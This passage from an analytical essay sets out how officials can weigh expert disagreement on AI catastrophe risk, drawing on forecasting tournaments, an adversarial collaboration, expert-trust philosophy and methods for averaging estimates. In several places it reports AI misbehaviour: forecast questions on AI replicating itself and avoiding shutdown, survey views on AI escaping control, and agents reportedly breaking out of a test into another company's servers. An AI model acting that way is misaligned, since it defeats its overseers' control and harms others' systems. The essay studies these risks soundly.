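In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

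Suppose two advisers accept both figures, but A gives rapid progress a 10% chance and B gives it 80%. For simplicity, both assume progress will otherwise be slow.

- A: 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.4%
- B: 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 1% = 4.2%

Expert B's estimate of the risk is three times expert A's, although they agree completely about how dangerous each future would be. They should therefore argue about what AI will be able to do in 2030, and not waste their time on whether AI systems might resist being switched off.

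Two people who accept these figures and disagree only about progress can differ by at most four percentage points, because someone certain of rapid progress would estimate 5% and someone certain of slow progress 1%. An adviser whose estimate is far above 5%, such as the illustrative Adviser C in the table, must think rapid progress is more dangerous than the median panellist does, or have a different harm or date in mind.

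| Illustrative advisers | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe if slow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| B | 80% | 5% | 1% | 4.2% |
| C | 80% | 30% | 1% | 24.2% |

A's and C's estimates are 22.8 points apart. Adopting C's view of progress would raise A's estimate only to 4.2%, and adopting C's view of the danger would raise it only to 3.9%, so A would have to adopt both to reach C's estimate. But if C adopted either of A's views, C's estimate would fall to about 4%. If progress turned out to be slow, both would estimate 1%. If it turned out to be rapid, A would estimate 5% and C 30%, widening the gap to 25 points.

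The pace of AI progress matters much less for some other risks. The panel's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach USD 46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and USD 70 billion if it is rapid. Both figures are more than double the 2025 total of nearly USD 21 billion, so an agency that fights fraud can plan for a doubling without deciding which experts are right about the pace.

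Even this panel disagreed about definitions, and so about how much of the total risk of a global catastrophe to attribute to AI. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others treated the main routes that don't involve AI as separate risks. Two panellists could therefore assign the same probability to an engineered pandemic in which the attackers asked a chatbot for help, but only one of them would count it as an AI catastrophe.

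### Eight weeks of structured argument

The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to fully testing such a procedure in April and May 2023. It ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it at length in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and published a journal article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

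The team chose 22 people because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the team expected each to give more than 10%. The team began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the groups were selected this way, the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

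The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. In a survey at the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms that group used.

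Their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 barely converged.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 points. Nearly all of the movement was on the concerned side, and little of it was due to the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them credited how policymakers and the public reacted to AI risk after GPT-4's release, and one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as a catastrophe under the project's definition, and the sixth gave no reason.

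Members of each camp also disagreed among themselves. The lowest final estimate in the concerned camp was 2.4%, close to the sceptics' highest of 2% and far from the concerned camp's own highest of 55%. An official who knows only that an adviser belongs to the "concerned" camp therefore knows very little about the adviser's estimate.

Slow convergence may be normal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars asked about such projects described some change in their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Some of these scholars could run studies together and learn under what conditions each side's intuition held. The people arguing about AI had no experiment to run, and most of the questions they wrote will not have answers until 2030.

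### Where the two groups parted

*Definitions* explain only part of the gap. The project counted an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the world economy stays below USD 1 trillion a year or the population below one million. This leaves out a future in which billions of people survive but hold no power, which the AI Impacts surveys include. The team also asked about a lower threshold, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100. The median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The concerned figure was therefore 32 times the sceptics' figure, down from about 170 times, but the difference in percentage points was larger.

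The sceptics and the concerned group agreed on much of how AI would progress. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10%. The two groups disagreed about what such abilities would lead to. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance to a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

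The two groups disagreed sharply about timing. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. But they gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods and a wider range of harms. However, the question changed both the period and the list of harms, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the agreement.

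Most of the remaining disagreement is about *harm given progress*. The groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

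Sceptics also said that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while concerned participants said that many things would all have to go right for it to survive. These descriptions can lead to very different probabilities. For example, if extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of happening, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five independent safeguards, each with a 90% chance of holding, the probability of extinction is about 41%. An official can test the two descriptions by asking the worried adviser which single failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the sceptic which single safeguard would be enough to prevent one.

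The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. In the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on an effective altruism forum, one person suggested that this was natural, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is a strong sign that it is too weak. His objection is a good one, but it applies best to the claim that catastrophe is likely, and a reader can reject that claim and still find 0.12% too low.

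### The open questions that might have closed the gap

The participants and the team came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if it happened. The table shows the median answers for six of the events.

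| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate on its own and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Evidence of misalignment | 40% | 1% | 20% | 0.25% |
| Respected alignment researchers revise their views on AI risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
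| Superforecasters revise their views on AI risk | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Progress towards technologies able to cause human extinction | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |

The question about replication and shutdown did most to bring the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap for the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned participants would still be at 25%.

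Probability theory limits how much any such question can be expected to change someone's estimate. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will later rise above 1%. Otherwise, the average of the possible later estimates would exceed 0.1%, and the sceptic should raise the estimate today. So two people who start far apart and each trust their own view will both expect to stay far apart.

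The two groups also find different evidence informative. The concerned participants' most informative questions tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Several popular topics were almost useless to both groups, including whether US economic growth would average more than 4% from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require tests before AI models are deployed. An official would therefore learn little from growth figures about who is right about extinction.

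The conditional answers are rough. The team asked about "escalating warning shots", meaning two AI disasters with increasing numbers of deaths, in a quick version and a more carefully developed one. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe if the disasters happened at 37% on the quick version and 17% on the developed one. The answers are also three years old. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers. Asking the same 22 people the same questions now would be a cheap way to find out whether the sceptics' views have moved.

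### Unfamiliar arguments or selective exposure?

Perhaps many sceptics have never encountered the arguments for existential risk from AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew AI safety and what they believed about it. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded.

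A survey of experts found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and agreed that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Others saw it as an agent that could escape control, and expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. Experts who knew the concepts of AI safety better were less likely to hold the tool view. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

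Field's abstract misstates the survey's best-known figure. He writes there that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek resources. His results section shows that 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Many of these experts were also unfamiliar with technical terms from machine learning itself, and 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, so some of the unfamiliarity with instrumental convergence may reflect how specialised researchers are.

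Field suggests that some scepticism stems more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If he is right, officials should want sceptical advisers to read more before giving an estimate. But selective exposure would produce the same result if people who already found the danger plausible went on to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample, about 9% of respondents, learned the terms because they had chosen to work on the problem. Most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

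The link is also weaker than Field suggests when he calls it a strong correlation. The coefficient between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could just as easily blame their worry on ignorance.

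Field included a small experiment that bears on the choice between the two readings. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Agreement with the safety statements shifted slightly towards concern, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading one short passage is also a poor test of what a course of study would do.

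The adversarial collaboration is a tougher test of the unfamiliarity explanation. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could state the other side's case, and changed their estimates by 0.02 points. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their scepticism. But the team picked sceptics who had kept their estimates low through an earlier tournament, so it may have left out the people whom arguments could persuade. A typical machine-learning researcher who has never thought about the problem might still change their mind. An official can find out which kind of sceptic an adviser is by asking for the best argument on the other side, and should ask worried advisers for the best sceptical argument.

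Field's figures also show why definitions have to come first. In his sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since a risk can be overstated and still worth a researcher's concern, but a newspaper could quote either figure as the opinion of AI experts.

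### Exposure, responsibility and what to count

Advisers may also disagree about who is exposed to AI risks, which is mostly a question of fact. Whether hospitals are more exposed than banks to a particular failure depends on which systems each uses and what happens when those systems go wrong, and investigators can find out both.

Disagreement about who is responsible for dealing with a risk can mix facts and values. Saeri and colleagues, who asked their Delphi panel about both exposure and responsibility, define responsibility in three parts: who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Only the second is purely about values. The panellist who would not hold regulators responsible for AI-assisted fraud was probably disputing what regulators ought to do, since they can clearly do something about fraud. If advisers disagree about who should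 act, an official can ask the three questions separately and may find that the advisers disagree on only one.

Values also affect how people rank the risks themselves, even when they agree on the facts. Suppose two officials agree that one risk has a 1% chance of killing a million people, and that biased software has a 50% chance of denying two million people a fair hearing for a job or a loan. The expected harm is 10,000 deaths from the first and one million unfair denials from the second. An official who thinks 50 denials are as bad as one death will put the biased software first, because its expected harm equals 20,000 deaths. One who thinks it takes 200 denials to match a death will put the deadly risk first. The order changes at 100 denials per death.

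People who agreed on the sceptics' 0.12% could also disagree about how much weight to give future generations. Multiplying 0.12% by a world population of about eight billion gives almost ten million expected deaths, without counting anybody not yet born. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent will get a vastly larger number. Others think that ministers owe more to people who are alive now, or distrust any method in which tiny probabilities can dominate a budget.

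### What new evidence can settle

Advisers can settle disagreements about definitions by agreeing on a written definition, without new evidence. Some may still dislike the wording, for example because they think every future catastrophe will involve AI, but they can then give estimates for the same event.

Time will settle many disagreements about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios describe AI in 2030, so by then A and B will know which of them expected too much or too little. For C, as the example showed, learning this may end the argument or make it worse.

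Evidence can settle only part of the disagreement about how harmful AI would be if it advances. Tests can show whether systems deceive, copy themselves or resist shutdown, and incidents can show how fast companies and governments respond. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration treated such tests as relevant. But nobody can observe how often very advanced AI kills everyone, and the two sides would still differ over how much weight to give theoretical arguments. Researchers can study part of that difference too. Rosenberg and colleagues want to know whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than others, and whether they trust such arguments on subjects other than AI.

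Disagreements about timing become easier to settle as the dates approach, but that is little help with forecasts about 2045 and no help with forecasts about 2450. Most of the project's questions will resolve by 2030, and the results will show which group was better at forecasting the years since 2023. The team leaves open how much that record should count when the same people make forecasts about 2100.

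Evidence can show how many people lose their rights, but not how many lost rights equal a death. Sometimes an official doesn't need to settle the probabilities either. One sceptic in the collaboration thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". If two advisers' estimates differ by 24 percentage points but both would approve the same programme, their disagreement doesn't affect the budget, so it makes sense to ask each of them for a spending plan before asking for a probability.

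## Deciding whose judgment to trust and how to combine estimates

An official who knows why two advisers disagree may still be unable to tell which is right. In the philosophy paper *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone with no reliable opinion on a subject can justifiably trust one expert more than another. Much of what experts say in their own support is *esoteric*, meaning only specialists can check it, so Goldman proposes five signs of expertise that laypeople can check: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. All five work better for choosing a doctor than for choosing someone to forecast an event that has never happened.

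### Goldman's tests applied to AI risk

A listener who cannot judge an expert's premises can still follow the course of a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. Goldman thinks speed and polish are much weaker signs, because well-coached witnesses have them too. In the dispute over AI risk, comparing rebuttals often doesn't favour either side. By the end of the adversarial collaboration, for example, each side could state the other's best arguments. But non-specialists can judge some of the disputed questions themselves. Whether a company would notice that its system was misbehaving and withdraw it is a question about organisations, and an official who has overseen product recalls may judge it better than a machine-learning researcher.

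Credentials show that other experts have found someone competent, but only in skills those experts can test. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. The award is excellent evidence that all three understand neural networks, but it can't help an official decide which of them to trust about the risk of extinction from AI, which Hinton and Bengio take seriously and LeCun does not. No institution certifies people to predict extinction, because examiners would have no way to check the predictions.

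Goldman shows why interests matter by comparing studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An official can easily find out who pays an adviser, but in the AI debate nearly everyone has something at stake. Companies gain when people believe their products are powerful and lose when governments restrict them. Safety organisations raise money from donors who fear AI, and critics of those organisations have audiences of their own. Goldman also warns that a whole field can share a bias, for instance by exaggerating its findings to compete for funds. Checking interests is most useful when a statement goes against the speaker's own, so a company's admission that its model broke into another organisation's systems deserves more trust than its assurance that the next model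 will be safe.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. A layperson who sees an astronomer get many such predictions right can conclude that she has special knowledge, without learning any astronomy. Track records can't be used this way for extinction forecasts, because nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction, and surviving the century would be compatible with either a 1% or a 20% risk. They can still be used for predictions about what AI will be able to do next year.

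*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute themselves, and argues that they can't count on reaching a better-justified opinion by judging the experts either. That seems right for disputes over extinction risk. For narrower questions, such as whether a model can find flaws in software, officials can and should use experts' track records.

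### When agreement adds nothing

Counting the experts on each side can mislead, as Goldman shows using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose an official gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and expert X endorses it. X would endorse the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so the official should multiply the odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of about 31%. If expert Y then agrees with X, how much this adds depends on how Y reached the same view.

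| How Y came to agree with X (illustrative) | Chance of Y agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of Y agreeing if it is false | Official's probability after hearing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated independently | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Was partly influenced by X | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Usually repeats X | 90% | 90% | 31% |

Goldman calls expert Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of expert X if Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement with X then adds no evidence, even if Y follows X only 40% of the time, and the agreement of a hundred such experts adds none either.

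Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. It could fail, for example, when people choose carefully whom to follow. If twenty biologists each compared several specialists and decided to rely on the same one, their choice is evidence of her competence, even if they then repeat whatever she tells them. But an official who already knows how good she is learns little from their choice.

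Officials can apply Goldman's point by asking each adviser where an estimate came from, then counting each source once, however many advisers relied on it. Suppose eight advisers took a figure of 20% from the same report, and two others each did their own analysis and arrived at 1%. The average across the ten advisers is 16.2%. If the official counts the report once, the average falls to 7.3%. Either average could be closer to the truth, but the first counts the same report eight times.

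### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers also disagree about how two equally well-informed experts should respond when they reach different answers. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who have been equally reliable in the past work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident and treat the other's answer as about as likely to be correct as their own. Adam Elga defends a similar position, the *equal weight view*. Both hold that a person must judge the other's reliability without relying on the disputed reasoning. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss an opponent as unreliable just for disagreeing.

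Thomas Kelly objects that giving both opinions equal weight leaves out the evidence the two people started with. If one friend added correctly and the other made a slip, the first has the better reason for their answer. Kelly thinks their disagreement adds to this evidence but doesn't replace it.

Elga allows an exception that matters for AI. In disputes about subjects such as abortion, the two sides disagree about so many related questions that neither has neutral grounds for regarding the other as equally reliable. The dispute over AI risk is partly like this. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters tried to change each other's minds about dangers to humanity. They disagreed about how dangerous the world is as well as about AI. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023)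 reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and the use of nuclear weapons.

The experts may have had worse reasons for not changing their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although the organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for support for their existing views because a wrong forecast could not embarrass them for decades. The people most worried about AI also made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

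Unlike the two friends, officials usually have no answer of their own to defend. If they have no reason to think one adviser more reliable, giving both equal weight is a sensible start. On Kelly's argument, they should depart from equal weight when they can see a mistake in one adviser's reasoning. Some mistakes are visible without any knowledge of AI. For example, an adviser's estimates contradict each other if they put the chance of human extinction above the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies.

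### The gap between specialists and superforecasters

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the probability of two outcomes. A *catastrophe* was an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and *extinction* included any fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI in a summary written with the institute.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
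|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The groups' estimates overlapped despite the gap between their medians. About a quarter of the specialists gave 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median.

Goldman's tests give reasons to discount both groups a little. According to a passage of the tournament's report, quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement treats AI as one of the world's most pressing problems, so many of the experts may have taken their views from the same few writers. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out,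 compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The superforecasters aren't independent of one another either. Hadshar describes them as a relatively small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

The organisers tried to make up for the lack of a track record with *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other participants will say. The best scorers gave lower estimates of extinction from AI. The five top-scoring AI specialists had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for the AI specialists as a whole. Nobody has shown that people who predict others well also predict the distant future well, so this is not a strong reason to prefer the lower figures. Five people are also a very small sample, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters,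 whom they knew.

Specialists and superforecasters agreed much more about what to do than about the probabilities. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share, so their dispute would not have changed where the next grant went. They differed only when dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these threats. In that case, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in the survey after the tournament.

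### Who has been right about AI so far

By September 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions concerned tests of AI, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

| Test of AI | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
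|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition-style mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. This is good evidence against relying on superforecasters alone to predict what AI will be able to do within a few years.

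The specialists' advantage disappears when all 38 questions are counted. Superforecasters and people forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate, and the gap between the best and worst groups was small enough to be due to chance. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the specialists were further off. Specialists forecast that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may expect faster progress in their own fields, which was correct for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue.

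For an official worried about catastrophe, the most important result is that participants' accuracy had correlations close to zero with their estimates of long-term risk. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and found that those who had been right about the recent past were neither consistently alarmed nor consistently calm about 2100. An official can use these track records to choose whose forecast of next year's models to use, but not yet to decide whose estimate of extinction to believe.

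More recent evidence points to the same bias on capabilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which the institute published in 2026 and which draws on its standing panel, says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Individual forecasts also differ widely from the panel's medians. A quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a hard set of programming problems by 2030, far higher than the typical panellist's forecast. The institute wants to find out which panellists prove most accurate on such questions and what those panellists believe about other questions.

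*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in its forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. An official who asks one expert for a plausible range will therefore get one that is too narrow. If "variation" means variance, the full range is about 1.4 times as wide as one expert's.

Because experts know only particular subjects, an official can also ask different people for different parts of an estimate. For example, AI specialists might estimate a 60% chance that a model able to disable a power grid will exist by 2030, and grid engineers might estimate a 10% chance of a successful attack if such a model exists. Multiplying these illustrative figures gives a 6% chance of a successful attack using such a model. The method works only if both groups have the same model in mind,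 so the official has to write down exactly what the model can do before asking the engineers.

### Three averages of the same four estimates

Suppose an official has four independent advisers, no reason to prefer any of them, and their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe: 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 15.3%. The median, halfway between the two middle estimates, is 5.5%.

Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the four answers become odds of 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1. Their logarithms to base 10 are about −3.00, −2.00, −0.95 and 0, and their mean is −1.49. Converting this back gives odds of 0.0326, or a probability of 3.2%.

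The three methods respond very differently when one adviser changes an extreme answer.

| Method | 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | Lowest answer becomes 0.0001% | Highest answer becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.3% | 15.3% | 25.3% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Mean of the log odds | 3.2% | 0.6% | 5.3% |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice when the estimates represent rival accounts of the world, one of which is correct, and the official can't tell which. If 500 separate dangers each have a 0.1% chance of ending in disaster and another 500 each have a 20% chance, about 100 of the 1,000 will end in disaster, and the arithmetic mean gives the correct figure of 10%. Averaging the log odds gives 1.6%, so an official who used that method would prepare for 16 disasters. But a single adviser who says 90% without much thought can dominate the arithmetic mean.

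Averaging the log odds makes more sense when the advisers are trying to measure the same thing and their errors are as likely to multiply the true odds by ten as to divide them by ten. It also stays consistent when new evidence arrives. If a discovery doubles each adviser's odds, the combined odds double too, and the probability goes from 3.2% to 6.1%. With the arithmetic mean, the order of updating and averaging matters, since averaging the four revised answers gives 21.8%, while revising the old average gives 26.5%. But averaging log odds gives tiny probabilities great influence, and few people can tell whether they believe 0.1% or 0.0001%. An adviser who answers 0% makes the combined estimate zero, whatever the others think.

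The median limits the effect of careless answers at both extremes. In the tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, though the institute found no evidence that it beat extending current trends. This result comes from short-term questions, many of them about slow-moving trends or events that didn't happen, so it is weak evidence about cases where the most alarmed adviser might be the only one who has understood the problem.

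*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a contest essay by Bates, argues that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from an AI system out of human control at about 1.6% and considers it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. Even if that is correct, it can be a poor guide to policy, because most of the expected harm may come from the less likely worlds in which the risk is high. In a forum discussion of the essay, Bates defended the log-odds method as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable argument for simple means.

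An average is a poor summary of two camps. If three advisers say 0.1% and three say 20%, the arithmetic mean and the median are both about 10%, a figure that none of the six believes. A seventh adviser would move the median to 0.1% or 20%, depending on which camp they joined. The official should report both camps' figures, with the reasons for each. If the decision requires a single number, the official can weight each figure by how likely they think that camp is to be right. Giving the worried camp a one-in-four chance produces 5.1%, and an even chance produces 10%. A minister who disagrees can then challenge that probability, instead of a choice of average that looks like a technical detail.

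### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Some critics think officials shouldn't combine these numbers at all. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate risk by counting similar past cases, such as accidents among drivers in the same city, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers use physical theory and records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but no comparable theory predicts how technology and governments will develop. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the forecasters' written reasoning from the tournament and found speculation much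 like anyone else's, for example that an AI system might cool the planet so that computers run faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't identify people who exaggerate rare dangers. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event with one who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast separate sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

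That number depends heavily on the set-up. A rough calculation suggests that about 1,000 questions would be enough if both people answered the same ones and all concerned events with a true probability below 1%. The second forecaster would expect ten of the events to happen, and only about five would. Testing people on rare events is therefore feasible, and the Forecasting Research Institute is working on better ways to forecast them. But skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to AI, so this answers only the statistical part of the objection.

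Narayanan and Kapoor also see a problem of legitimacy. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom, for instance by banning the release of open models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one. This argument is strong against bans but weaker against spending on research or secure test facilities, which restricts few people. Governments already spend money without reliable odds, as when defence ministries buy equipment for wars whose likelihood nobody can calculate.

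A reader commenting on the essay argues that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. Their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is itself a judgement about the probability of something that has never happened. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. An official should require policies to help in both cases.

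Supporters of forecasting add that someone who calls a risk "negligible" has still estimated it, only less clearly. When researchers asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to phrases such as "probable", the answers varied widely. Numbers don't guarantee understanding either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

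A forecast of extinction usually allows for whatever people will do to prevent it, so even a more accurate one can't show what would happen if they did nothing. If astronomers were certain that engineers would deflect every dangerous asteroid, they would put the risk of an impact near zero, but a treasury that cut the deflection programme because of that figure would bring the danger back. An official should therefore ask for two estimates, one with the proposed programme and one without it, much as the Delphi study did with its two scenarios.

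Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can inform policy, especially forecasts of economic effects or of performance on realistic tasks, because such events happen often enough to show who forecasts them well. They also said that if they had to rely on either group in the tournament, they would choose the superforecasters, since past research found that specialists forecast worse. A year later, the institute published its check, in which specialists did better than superforecasters on AI and no worse overall. Officials therefore have reason to give specialists at least equal weight on milestones and to plan for faster progress than either group's median forecast.

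## The argument for preparing for the worst

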